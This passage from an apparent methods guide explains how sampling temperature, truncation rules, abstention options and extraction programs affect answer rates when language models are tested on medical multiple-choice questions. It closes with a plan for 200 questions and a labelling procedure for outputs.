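Derailment matters most for models that reason before they name a letter. If the letter comes first, only the first few tokens need to be coherent, and a reader can still find the answer even if the rest is nonsense. If the letter comes after 400 tokens of discussion, a derailment anywhere in that discussion can prevent it from appearing. D'Amario and colleagues report that Meditron3-8B generally weighed the options before it reached a conclusion.

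The risk of sampling an unsuitable token can grow very quickly with temperature. Suppose that at some step the right token has a probability of 99.9% at T = 1.0, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the other 0.1% equally. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling changes the unsuitable tokens' combined probability to 0.0001% at T = 0.7 and 4% at T = 1.3. If every step looked like this and any unsuitable token ruined the reply, a 400-token reply would succeed almost always at T = 0.7, 67% of the time at T = 1.0, and practically never at T = 1.3. The risk is lower in real text, since many steps have several acceptable continuations and models often recover from an odd word. Still, the example shows how a model's answers could disappear over a narrow range of temperatures.

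A small risk at each token that the text goes wrong and never reaches an answer would be enough to produce Meditron3-8B's answer rates. If its replies averaged 400 tokens, a risk of 0.011% per token would produce its answer rate of 95.7% at T = 0.6, and a risk of 0.19% would produce its 47% at T = 1.0. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which can write out long reasoning before its final response, kept an answer rate of 97.9% at T = 1.0. At the same length, its risk would have been about 0.005% per token. Long replies alone therefore do not cause non-answers, and the two models must have differed in how easily their text went wrong.

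Two papers dispute the assumption that every token carries an equal, independent risk. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and that errors elsewhere seldom matter, partly because models correct themselves as they write. If only 36 of 400 tokens could derail a reply, a risk of 0.002 at each would leave 93% of replies intact instead of 45%. Arbuzov and colleagues synthesize other people's results and acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on one benchmark. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) similarly argues that reliability declines more because of a task's structure, such as the number of facts to combine, than because of the number of tokens.

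Both arguments concern ordinary errors in long texts. A high temperature makes thousands of unsuitable tokens more likely at once, so even a routine word can come out as nonsense, and the assumption that most positions are safe becomes weaker. That assumption may still hold at moderate temperatures. According to La Rosa, *Control the Temperature* (2025) traces high-temperature losses in mathematics to wrong tokens at a few critical positions. The formula is too crude to predict an answer rate and is best used to show how a small risk can have a large effect.

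### Replies that never reach an answer

La Rosa tested 13 open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. The main temperature test used no truncation. La Rosa ran 50 questions from each set three times at each temperature, with limits of 512 tokens for GSM8K and 1,024 for MMLU-Pro.

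When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the 13 models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. In all six, the share of outputs that hit the limit or contained no readable answer (excluding correct ones) rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of complete but wrong answers fell or stayed level. The table shows three of these six models and, in the last row, one of the other seven.

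| Model | Accuracy, T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 | Hit the limit, T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 38% | 10% | 11% | 22% | 86% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 47% | 36% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39% | 41% | 22% | 47% | 38% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 61% | 65% | 10% | 12% | 12% |

Outputs can hit the limit for different reasons at different temperatures. La Rosa had another model, Claude Fable 5.1, classify 152 outputs from four of the models without being told which model or temperature had produced them. The sample included 16 Llama-3.1-8B outputs that had hit the limit. All eight from T = 0.7 were coherent reasoning that had been cut off, and all eight from T = 1.3 had degenerated. One of the degenerate replies began with a sensible plan for an accounting problem and ended in strings such as "sediment conduit France called coaching". The sample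 was small, and Claude marked 34 of its 152 labels as borderline.

Of the 26 outputs in the sample from which the grading program could extract no answer, 15 contained a clear answer in a form the program did not recognise, six were degenerate, and only four were refusals. On the arithmetic task, by contrast, the program took the last number in a reply as the answer. Incoherent text usually contains a number, so the program graded many broken replies as wrong answers rather than non-answers.

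These results also allow a rough check of the accumulation formula. At T = 1.3, 14% of Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU-Pro replies and 49% of its arithmetic replies ended before the limit. Across the models, typical replies at T = 0.7 were 398 tokens long on MMLU-Pro and 212 on the arithmetic. These figures imply a risk of about 0.5% per token on MMLU-Pro and 0.3% on the arithmetic. Longer replies failed more often, as the formula predicts, but a constant risk would have given the same figure for both tasks. The text of the harder task may have been easier to derail.

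Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in later training, yet Hermes-3-8B lost half as much accuracy on MMLU-Pro at higher temperatures. Later training can therefore considerably change how sensitive a model is to temperature, which makes the gap between Meditron3-8B and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B less surprising. La Rosa's study does not identify which part of the training is responsible.

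A reply can also continue past its natural end, because temperature affects the end token like any other. If that token has a 95% probability when the reply is complete, the two-way formula gives 81% at T = 2. If a reply gives B as its answer and then continues, the added text may support C, which turns an answer into a contradictory output.

The software also has to check for the right stop token. The settings that D'Amario and colleagues published list one, which marks the end of a turn in Llama 3 chat models. D'Amario and colleagues write that the model was instruction-tuned, meaning specifically trained to follow instructions, but the developers write on their own page, EPFLiGHT's *Meditron3 8B*, that it was not. If the developers are right, the model might end its text with a different token, and the software would let it continue. That fault would be present at every temperature, so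 it could add to the jump at T = 1.0 but could not explain it alone. If the model was not instruction-tuned, learned caution is also a less likely cause, since Ling and colleagues trace "Unknown" choices mainly to instruction tuning.

### What truncation can recover

If improbable tokens are causing the non-answers, removing those tokens should restore the answers. Besides top-k and top-p, La Rosa tested two newer rules. Min-p, introduced in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.05, the cut-off is 4.5% when the top token's probability is 90%, and 1% when it is 20%. Min-p is therefore stricter when the model is confident than when several continuations are plausible. Top-nσ keeps the tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest one. Temperature rescales all logits equally,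 so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature.

The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, averaged over four versions of the model stored at different levels of precision. Without truncation, its accuracy at a temperature of 0.7 was 47.8%.

| Truncation | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 7.0% |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 46.0% | 16.0% |
| Top-k, 40 | 43.3% | 26.8% |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 50.8% | 39.5% |
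| Top-nσ, 1.0 | 50.5% | 48.8% |

Top-p probably performed weakly because it keeps many unlikely tokens when a higher temperature raises their combined probability. In the example with 10,000 unsuitable tokens, the right token's probability falls to 82% at T = 1.5, so top-p keeps about 7,000 of the unsuitable tokens to reach 95%. Min-p would keep none of them. Applying top-p before temperature avoids the problem, and in La Rosa's test that order raised accuracy at T = 1.3 from 16.0% to 37.5%.

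La Rosa does not rank the rules, because the study compared each one only with plain sampling and the most effective one varied between models. On models that kept their accuracy, none of the rules helped at T = 0.7 or T = 1.0. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) describes a newer rule whose cut-off also does not depend on temperature. At T = 10, replies generated with it to general prompts still won 52.8% of comparisons with greedy decoding.

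Truncation makes Meditron3-8B's collapse harder to explain, because D'Amario and colleagues had already limited each draw to 75 candidate tokens, apparently at all three temperatures. In the example above, that limit would leave the unsuitable tokens with less than one chance in 100,000 at T = 1.0. Improbable tokens could have caused so much damage only if the model's probabilities were already much flatter than in the example. The repetition penalty, which La Rosa did not use, might have flattened them, because it lowers the scores of more and more ordinary words as a reply gets longer.

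### Telling a withheld answer from a broken one

The most direct test is to read the replies. A random sample of 100 of Meditron3-8B's 476 "Hallucinate or None" replies at T = 1.0 would estimate the share of abstentions to within about ten percentage points. Mixing in replies from T = 0.3 and hiding the temperatures would keep readers' expectations from influencing the labels. Meditron3-8B did become more reluctant to answer if most of the replies were coherent and ended by asking for further tests or calling the case unclear, but "reluctant" would be the wrong description if most broke down into fragments or unrelated words. Replies that chose one option and later another would suggest that the model failed to stop after answering or that its reasoning drifted.

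The lengths of the replies would also help, and an evaluator who has saved the outputs can measure them without running the model again. D'Amario and colleagues allowed 1,500 new tokens for a one-paragraph reply, so a normal reply should have ended well before the limit. If most of the 476 ran to 1,500 tokens, the model had probably drifted off topic or failed to stop. If most ended on their own after a paragraph, the model finished without making a usable choice, which is more consistent with a withheld answer.

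Raising the limit to 3,000 tokens would show whether the longest replies needed more room. Coherent reasoning should then reach an answer, while degenerate text would continue without one. If many of Meditron3-8B's non-answers became answers, that would mean the limit had caused them, though this would be surprising because the original limit was already generous.

Truncation was already on for Meditron3-8B, so the useful experiment is to apply a stricter rule, such as min-p or top-k with k = 10, and keep everything else unchanged. If the model then gave answers again, the less probable tokens had been causing the non-answers. Some of those non-answers may have been sensible, since a strict rule can also remove a rare but reasonable "I cannot tell", so the evaluator would still have to read some of the original replies. If the non-answers persisted, the model's most probable continuations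 were leading to them, and the next things to change would be the prompt and the repetition penalty.

Running the same question repeatedly shows whether non-answers are concentrated in particular questions. D'Amario and colleagues already have ten runs per question, so they would only need to count the non-answers for each. If every question had the same 52% chance of a non-answer in each run, about ten of the 91 questions would have two or fewer non-answers or eight or more. If many more questions did, the chance of a non-answer would seem to depend on the question. That could be because Meditron3-8B was cautious about difficult cases, but cases that prompt longer discussions would also derail more often. A result close to ten would suggest that breakdowns occur at random, and would be hard to reconcile with caution about difficult cases.

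Asking for only the answer letter removes the discussion, where a reply can go wrong. If Meditron3-8B's answer rate at T = 1.0 returned to about 97%, the problem arose during the discussion, either because the text broke down or because the reasoning led to a hedged conclusion. If the replies still said that the model could not decide, the model was abstaining. Replies that were empty or did not follow the instruction would point to the prompt format, which is already suspect because the model produced no output for the second prompt. Asking for only the letter can also change accuracy, so the score from this test should not replace the original one.

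An evaluator who can run the model locally can also add "The answer is" after the question and read off the probabilities of A to E as the next token. If the five option letters together had 95% of the probability at T = 1.0, Meditron3-8B would nearly always answer once it reached that point, so the answers must have been lost earlier. If the letters had only half the probability and words such as "unclear" had most of the rest, the model would often give no answer even without a long discussion. Repeating this test on the broken replies, with each one cut just before the text goes wrong, would show whether the model could still have answered at that point.

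These probabilities cannot show whether a withheld answer reflects real doubt. Ling and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned Olmo-3-7B on logic problems. They compared the problems on which it chose "Unknown" with those it got wrong even without that option. The probability of "Unknown" differed between the two groups by a factor of about 2.7, whereas adding "Unknown" to the prompt had raised it by a factor of about 120,000.

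## Choosing the temperatures, the number of runs and the answer options

A test of how temperature affects non-answers should include the temperature used in practice, a greedy baseline and at least one higher temperature. The greedy baseline shows how often the model fails to answer when sampling has almost no effect. Without it, an evaluator might blame a high temperature for failures like MedFound-7B's, which occurred without any sampling. The higher temperature shows how far the setting can rise above the one used in practice before the model starts to answer less often.

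The choice of the higher temperature depends on the model. Meditron3-8B broke down between T = 0.6 and T = 1.0, while the general models of similar size that Li and colleagues tested broke down between 1.3 and 1.6. For a medical model of that size, temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 would cover both ranges.

All other settings, including the truncation rule, any repetition penalty, the length limit and the prompt, should stay the same across temperatures, ideally at their working values. The length limit needs to be well above the longest normal reply. Small changes to the prompt can matter more than temperature. When Machcha and colleagues gave models an option to abstain on MedQA questions, Qwen3-14B chose it 22% of the time. That fell to 1% when they put four worked examples before each question.

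A company can update a hosted model without notice, so it is safer to mix the temperatures within each session than to run all of T = 0 one week and all of T = 1.0 the next. Otherwise an update between the two sets of runs would look like an effect of temperature.

### Checking that the service applies the setting

Control over temperature can differ between models from the same company and between ways of accessing the same model. Some hosted models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 in Ashrafi and Daneshjou's tests, do not let users change the temperature. Wulcan, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction*, used GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service, which in 2024 accepted temperatures from 0 to 2. They note that the web version of ChatGPT did not let users set the temperature.

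Before the test, an evaluator should check the provider's current documentation for the exact model version to find out whether the model accepts a temperature setting, what its range and default are, whether turning on reasoning changes this, and whether the user can also set top-p. Providers change these rules, so the evaluator should record the date of the check.

A short test can confirm that the temperature setting has an effect. The evaluator asks the model to name any animal in one word, 50 times at the lowest temperature and 50 times at the highest. The replies should nearly all match at the lowest temperature and vary more at the highest. If they vary equally at both, the service probably isn't applying the setting. If they never vary at either temperature, one animal may be far more probable than the others, and the evaluator needs a different question.

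Long replies are less suitable for this check because greedy decoding does not always repeat them exactly. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) ran 876 prompts five times each with greedy decoding. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

### What a study loses by dropping high temperatures

A pilot can lead researchers to drop the most informative temperatures, as happened in Wulcan and colleagues' study of veterinary records. The researchers gave GPT-4o the records of 250 cats and asked whether each record mentioned each of six signs of bowel disease, such as vomiting and weight loss, for a total of 1,500 questions. The model had to answer "true" or "false", quote the supporting text and return both in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. The researchers ran the full set five times at T = 0, 0.5 and 1.0. They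 left out 1.5 and 2 because early trials at those temperatures had produced high failure rates and invalid JSON.

Temperature made little difference within the range they kept. The accuracy of the answers did not change significantly, and more than 99% of the outputs were valid JSON at every setting. Agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect), fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. Agreement among five human readers was lower, at 0.80. But the pilot had found frequent failures at 1.5, so a reader who saw only these results might underestimate how much GPT-4o responds to temperature.

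Wulcan and colleagues wanted a reliable tool for searching records, so they had no reason to continue with settings that failed. But dropping a temperature because it produces too many non-answers removes the effect that a study of non-answers is meant to measure. We cannot tell from their results at what temperature between 1.0 and 1.5 the failures began, whether the broken JSON still contained readable answers, or whether the remaining answers were still accurate.

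A small extra test would have answered most of these questions. GPT-4o cost Wulcan and colleagues about 0.7 cents per record, so five runs of 50 records at each of T = 1.25 and T = 1.5 would have cost about $3.50. If a model fails nearly every time at one setting in a pilot, an evaluator can use fewer questions at that setting but should still report the answer rate.

The researchers in this study corrected the few invalid JSON outputs by hand, so these counted as answers, but an automated system might not have been able to read them. Evaluators should therefore save and count the outputs before repairing them. GPT-4o became worse at following the rules for quoting the records at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, even though its true-or-false answers held up, so a strict formatting rule can give early warning of problems at higher temperatures.

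### How many runs each question needs

Larsen measured how often a model's decision to refuse changes between repeated runs. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 prompts, all harmful requests from two standard collections. Each model answered every prompt at four temperatures, using five random seeds (the numbers that determine the random draws) at each temperature, which gave 70,080 replies. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt "flipped" if its five replies at one temperature did not all get the same label.

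The table shows the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B. It also shows how often the majority label from one or three runs matched the majority from all five, using labels from a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B.

| Llama 3.1 8B | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that flipped | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| One run matches the majority of five | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
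| Three runs match the majority of five | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

Between T = 0 and T = 1.0, the flip rate rose from 4.9% to 12.6% for Gemma 3 12B, from 9.2% to 22.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 12.0% to 18.4% for Qwen 3 8B. Larsen recommends one run per prompt with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, or ten if the evaluator pools results from several temperatures.

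These recommendations are best treated as minimums. Larsen drew the smaller samples from the same five runs that determined the majority answer, so they agree with that answer more often than fresh runs would. The majority of all five runs matches itself by definition, so the study cannot show that five runs are enough.

Some of the flips came from the labelling rather than the model. With greedy decoding, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the replies to nine of those prompts inconsistently. Labelling therefore caused at least nine of the 81 flips recorded for that model at T = 0. An evaluator can measure this noise by sending some identical replies to the judge more than once.

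Full compliance was least common at T = 1.0, at 3.0% of replies. Larsen warns that the replies may have become too incoherent to help with the harmful request, so the low rate may not show greater caution. The judge had no label for incoherent text and had to put such replies in one of the other categories. Meditron3-8B's apparent reluctance could also be due to incoherent output, so a medical test needs a separate label for failed outputs.

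Higher temperatures should require more runs for medical questions too, but the exact numbers probably differ. Refusing a harmful request is close to a yes-or-no decision, and safety training pushes models firmly towards one side. A medical question has four or five options, and the model may also give a non-answer. At T = 0.3, at least 82% of the prompts in Larsen's test kept the same label across five runs, while HuatuoGPT-o1-8B was fully consistent across ten runs on only 27% of D'Amario and colleagues' questions. Ten runs give more chances to disagree than five, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

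The right number of runs also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To estimate the non-answer rate for a whole test, adding questions usually helps more than repeating them. If the average non-answer rate is μ, the rates of individual questions have a standard deviation of σ, and the test has Q questions with R runs each, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

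√{ [σ² + (μ(1 − μ) − σ²) / R] / Q }

If μ is 20% and σ is 25 percentage points, the standard error with 200 questions is 2.8 points for one run, 2.0 for five and 1.9 for ten. Running 2,000 different questions once each would produce as many outputs as ten runs of 200, but would reduce the standard error to 0.9 points. Extra runs help more when the evaluator compares two temperatures on the same questions, because differences between questions then partly cancel out.

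Findings about individual questions need more runs. If a model refuses a particular question 10% of the time, five runs will miss the refusal 59% of the time, and ten runs will miss it 35% of the time. A majority label is also unreliable when a model's answers are divided between options. If it picks option B 60% of the time and option C otherwise, B will be the majority answer only 65% of the time with three runs and 73% of the time with nine. For such a question, the share of runs giving each option is more informative than the majority label.

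### Forced answers and explicit abstention options

An evaluator can require the model to choose one of the listed answers, or can add an abstention option such as "I don't know". If the model must choose, every non-answer breaks the instructions, so an increase in non-answers at high temperature is easy to notice, but the model has no permitted way to express justified uncertainty. An abstention option makes abstentions easy to count, but it changes the task, as Ling and colleagues found when they added "Unknown" to logic problems. The evaluator therefore needs to report results for the two versions separately.

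Machcha and colleagues' benchmark, MedAbstain, measures the effect of adding an abstention option. Each question appears in four versions, with or without that option and with or without the fact that matters most for the answer. GPT-4.1-mini chose which fact to remove. The table shows results for MedQA when the models answered without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy, no abstention option | Accuracy, option added | Abstained | Abstained, key fact removed |
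|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 80.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 68.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3% | 38.1% | 38.2% | 48.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.6% | 49.9% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.8% | 37.2% | 22.2% | 27.9% |

When given the option to abstain, Qwen2.5-7B did so on 38.2% of the questions, and its accuracy fell by 16 points. Abstaining on a random 38.2% would have lowered its accuracy by about 21 points, so the model was only slightly better than chance at abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

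GPT-4.1 never abstained, even though its accuracy without the option to abstain fell from 82.1% to 69.1% when the key fact was missing. The prompt may have contributed, because it told the models that exactly one option was correct and asked them to do their best to select it. The abstention rate of zero may also be unreliable, because GPT-4.1's step-by-step results for one pair of versions, with and without the key fact, are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

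The wording of the option matters too. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and difficult real cases from the JAMA medical journals. It replaced the correct answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", so the replacement was always the right choice. On the JAMA cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Blind guessing would pick the replacement 25% of the time.

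Guo and colleagues interpret this pattern as a growing reluctance to abstain as the wording gives the model less authority. A simpler explanation for part of it is that "None of the Above" is a more accurate answer than "I don't know" when a model has identified all three options as wrong. A neutral phrase such as "I cannot choose any of these answers" would suit both a model that is unsure and one that has rejected every option.

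Offering both kinds of abstention does not solve the problem. When Guo and colleagues added "I don't know" beside "None of the Above", the models chose the new option in only 5% to 9% of cases on average and wrong answers in 52% to 71%. With this option added, GPT-5.2's rate of wrong answers on MedQA rose by 7% when it reasoned step by step and fell by 2% when it answered directly.

*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents MedQAbstain, a benchmark designed to favor abstaining. It removes the correct answer, adds the option "I abstain" and describes the choice as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question. A low abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model had enough information to answer.

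Models that reason before answering may abstain even less. *AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that reasoning training reduced correct abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. On MediQ, the benchmark's medical collection, some models almost never abstained when they should have. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Machcha and colleagues saw a similar effect in Qwen3-14B, whose abstention rate on MedQA fell from 22% to 12% with its thinking mode on. An evaluator should therefore keep the reasoning setting fixed as well, and decide in advance whether doubts expressed during reasoning count as abstentions.

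These studies provide little evidence about the effect of temperature. Guo and colleagues ran every test at T = 0.7, and *AbstentionBench* used 0.8 for its main tests. It is still unknown whether a higher temperature makes models abstain more often when they should, and a temperature study with the right mix of questions could help answer this.

### Justified and needless abstention

A test needs some questions with a correct option and some without, because abstention is justified only when the correct option is missing. If every question has a correct option, every abstention counts against the model, and its best strategy is never to abstain. If none does, a model that always abstains gets a perfect score.

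*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) used this design with 500 MedQA questions, half of which had the correct option removed. Five models had to pick the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate. They then repeated the test with a safety prompt that encouraged them to abstain when uncertain. The table shows how often the models abstained when the correct option was missing.

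| Model | Standard prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36% | 58% |
| Grok 3 | 25% | 71% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19% | 35% |

In this table, Grok 3 improved most with the safety prompt, but part of that improvement came from a general tendency to abstain, because its accuracy on the intact questions also fell. The other four models lost an average of only one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions of MedQA and a second collection, AfriMed-QA. Accuracy measures needless abstention only indirectly, because it also falls when a model switches to a wrong option. Counting needless abstentions would separate the two.

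Guo and colleagues offered the abstention option only when the correct answer was missing, so their design cannot measure needless abstention. A model that chose "None of the Above" whenever it was available would have appeared to abstain appropriately.

Removing a key fact from a question, as Machcha and colleagues did, is closer to real practice but makes it less certain that abstaining is correct. Human annotators reviewed 49 of the altered questions and thought abstention appropriate for 38. The Qwen models checked abstained on seven questions, including five of the 38. Their precision (the share of abstentions that were justified) was 71%, and their recall (the share of the 38 questions on which they abstained) was 13%.

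The counts only weakly support Machcha and colleagues' conclusion that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily. Abstention was appropriate for 78% of the questions, so a model that abstained at random would have an expected precision of 78%, slightly better than the 71% observed. The models abstained on 13% of the questions where it was appropriate and on 18% (two of 11) of those where it was not. With only seven abstentions, the difference means little, but it shows why precision is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of questions. Reporting separate abstention rates for the two kinds of question avoids this problem.

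Removing the correct option may leave a defensible second choice, because licensing questions often ask for the "most likely" diagnosis or the "best" next step. The instructions should say that the correct answer may be missing, and a clinician should check that none of the remaining options is acceptable.

Needless abstention, where a model abstains on an intact question, can still be sensible if the model would otherwise have guessed wrongly. Running the same question with a forced answer helps to show whether it would have. If the model usually gets the forced version right, the abstention lost a correct answer, and if it usually gets it wrong, the abstention avoided an error.

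### A plan for 200 questions

Suppose a hospital plans to run a medical model at T = 0.7 and wants to test it on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The evaluator prepares two versions of the test.

In the forced version, the model must choose one of four answers to each of the 200 original questions. In the abstention version, each question also has the option "I cannot choose any of these answers", placed in a random position. In 100 of these questions, chosen at random, a clinician replaces the correct answer with a new wrong one. Every question in this version has five options, so the number of options doesn't reveal whether the correct answer is missing.

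| | Forced version | Abstention version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 intact | 100 intact, 100 with no correct answer |
| Runs at T = 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Runs at T = 0.7 | 10 | 10 |
| Runs at T = 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Runs at T = 1.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Total outputs | 6,600 | 6,600 |

Three greedy runs are enough to show whether the baseline gives the same answers each time. Some measures, such as the flip rate, grow with the number of runs. For these, the evaluator should compare the three greedy runs with only three runs from each of the other temperatures.

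The evaluation starts with a pilot of 20 questions, with three runs at each of the four temperatures for both versions, which gives 480 outputs. One person could read them in a little over five hours at the pace of D'Amario and colleagues' readers. The pilot should confirm that the temperature setting works, that normal replies end well before the length limit and that the grading program finds the answers a person can see. If nearly all outputs fail at T = 1.5, the evaluator can use only three runs at that temperature in the main evaluation but should not drop it.

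Reading all 13,200 outputs of the main test would take about 145 hours, so a program will have to sort most of them and people will check a sample. Under the same assumptions as before (a 20% non-answer rate that varies by 25 points between questions), ten runs would give a 95% margin of error of about four points for all 200 questions and five points for each group of 100. The plan can therefore detect a collapse like Meditron3-8B's, but it may miss a change of two or three points.

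Comparing the two groups of questions in the abstention version shows whether the extra abstentions are justified. Suppose that between T = 0.7 and T = 1.5, abstention rises from 40% to 55% on the questions with no correct answer and from 5% to 20% on the intact ones. Both rates have risen by 15 points, so the model is abstaining more whether or not the question has a correct answer. If the rate on the intact questions had stayed at 5%, the extra abstentions would all have been justified.

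## Sorting outputs into answers, abstentions, refusals and failures

Each of the hospital's 13,200 outputs needs a label before anyone can compute an answer rate. The labels should also distinguish between abstentions, refusals and failed outputs.

### A labelling procedure

The evaluator first saves each output unedited, along with its length and the code for why it ended (a natural stop, the length limit or an error). Labelling then takes three steps.

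1. Look for a single answer in the format that the prompt requested. If there is one, label the output an answer and record the letter. If the letter belongs to an explicit abstention option, label the output an abstention.
2. If there is no such answer, read the whole reply for a choice in another form, such as a drug's name instead of its letter, or a conclusion in the middle of a paragraph. This also counts as an answer, but record that it was buried.
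3. If there is still no answer, assign the first label in this table that fits.

| Label | When it applies | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Technical error | The service returned an error or no text | Failed output |
| Incoherent text | The reply turns into unrelated words or endless repetition before it reaches a conclusion | Failed output |
| Cut-off reply | The reply is coherent but hits the length limit before it reaches a conclusion | Failed output |
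| Refusal | The reply declines on grounds of safety, policy or the model's role | Refusal |
| Abstention | The reply expresses ignorance or an inability to decide | Abstention |
| Contradictory reply | The reply picks one option and later another, without withdrawing the first | Failed output |
| Several answers chosen | The reply picks two or more options together | Failed output |
| Other | Anything else, such as general remarks about the illness | Non-answer only |

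The order matters because a reply that repeats itself endlessly also hits the length limit, so it gets the same stop code as a reply that was merely cut off. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) tested small models on clinical notes and found that repetition caused most of the cases in which a program could find no structured answer.

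The "Other" label keeps evaluators from forcing odd replies into the wrong category. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) sorted faulty AI-written school test questions into ten classes, and an independent model found no fitting class for 21% to 43% of them. If more than a few percent of replies are labeled "Other", the evaluator should read those replies and consider adding a label.

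Labels should describe a reply's wording, not the model's supposed motive. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of AI advice on dental X-rays, GPT-5.4 marked 227 of 8,460 cases "unable to determine". The paper calls these policy refusals but also suggests that ambiguous images caused them, which would make them abstentions. By its wording, "unable to determine" is an abstention unless the reply gives a policy reason.

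Each output needs its own label, even when the question is the same. In *Do LLMs Have ‘the Eye’ for MRI?*, GPT-4o never gave a usable answer for 28% of the brain scan images. It sometimes raised ethical objections and sometimes said it could not decide, even for the same image.

The evaluator should retry only technical errors. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) repeated every failed request up to ten times, including cut-off replies and refusals. Of 240 failed first attempts, 225 eventually produced an answer, and the accuracy of one model, GLM-5, rose from 89.7% to 95.0%. Retrying every failure is reasonable in a test of medical knowledge, but in a study of non-answers it would remove most of the outputs the evaluator wants to count.

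An error code can also hide a refusal. Two of the refusals that Freyer and colleagues recorded arrived as HTTP 502 errors, which normally indicate a server fault, but the same two questions failed in all three runs. If one question keeps returning an error while others succeed, the evaluator should suspect a refusal.

### Replies that lean towards an answer

A reply that recommends more tests counts as an answer if it names one option as the most likely or the best, because a doctor can name the most likely diagnosis while still ordering tests. If the reply does not name one, it is an abstention, even if it describes one option more favorably.

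In practice, a reply can be counted as an answer if a reader can tell from it alone which single letter to mark. The reader should not know the correct answer, because someone who knows it is B is more likely to read B into a vague reply, which would inflate both the answer rate and the accuracy.

The same check applies to several other cases. "C. No, the cough points to B" is an answer of B, because the correction replaces C. "I am not a doctor, but B" is an answer with a disclaimer. A clear answer followed by unrelated text is still an answer, though the evaluator should record the extra text. If the evaluator flags these borderline replies, anyone who prefers a different rule can recompute the results.

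The invented replies below all respond to the earlier question about which drug is most likely causing a patient's dry cough: (A) amlodipine, (B) lisinopril, (C) metformin or (D) atorvastatin.

| Invented reply | Label |
|---|---|
| "I would order a chest X-ray first, but lisinopril is the most likely cause." | Answer (B), buried |
| "It could be lisinopril or amlodipine. I can't choose without knowing when each was started." | Abstention |
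| "I can't comment on prescribed drugs. A pharmacist should review them." | Refusal |
| "A and B are both correct." | Several answers chosen |
| "Metformin tends to upset the stomach and amlodipine to swell the ankles, whereas lisinopril is known to" | Cut-off reply |
| "Lisinopril raises bradykinin, which harbour Tuesday the of window per" | Incoherent text |

The cut-off reply would probably have answered B, but the reader should not fill in the missing answer, or infer one from the incoherent reply, which mentions lisinopril without giving it as the answer.

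### How extraction creates false non-answers

A program that looks for an answer in only one place will miss answers that appear elsewhere, and higher temperatures can make this more common. In *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (2026), Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues put 180 questions about the future of AI in pathology to three models available in 2024. The questions came from an earlier Delphi study, in which a panel of experts rates statements over several rounds to see where they agree. The researchers asked each model for a rating from 1 to 7 and an explanation of it, five times per question at each temperature. When their program found no separate rating, an analyst searched the explanation for one.

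| Questions out of 180 | T = 0 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, analyst found a buried rating | 71 | 127 | 134 |
| GPT-3.5, no rating in any of five replies | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, analyst found a buried rating | 2 | 67 | 98 |
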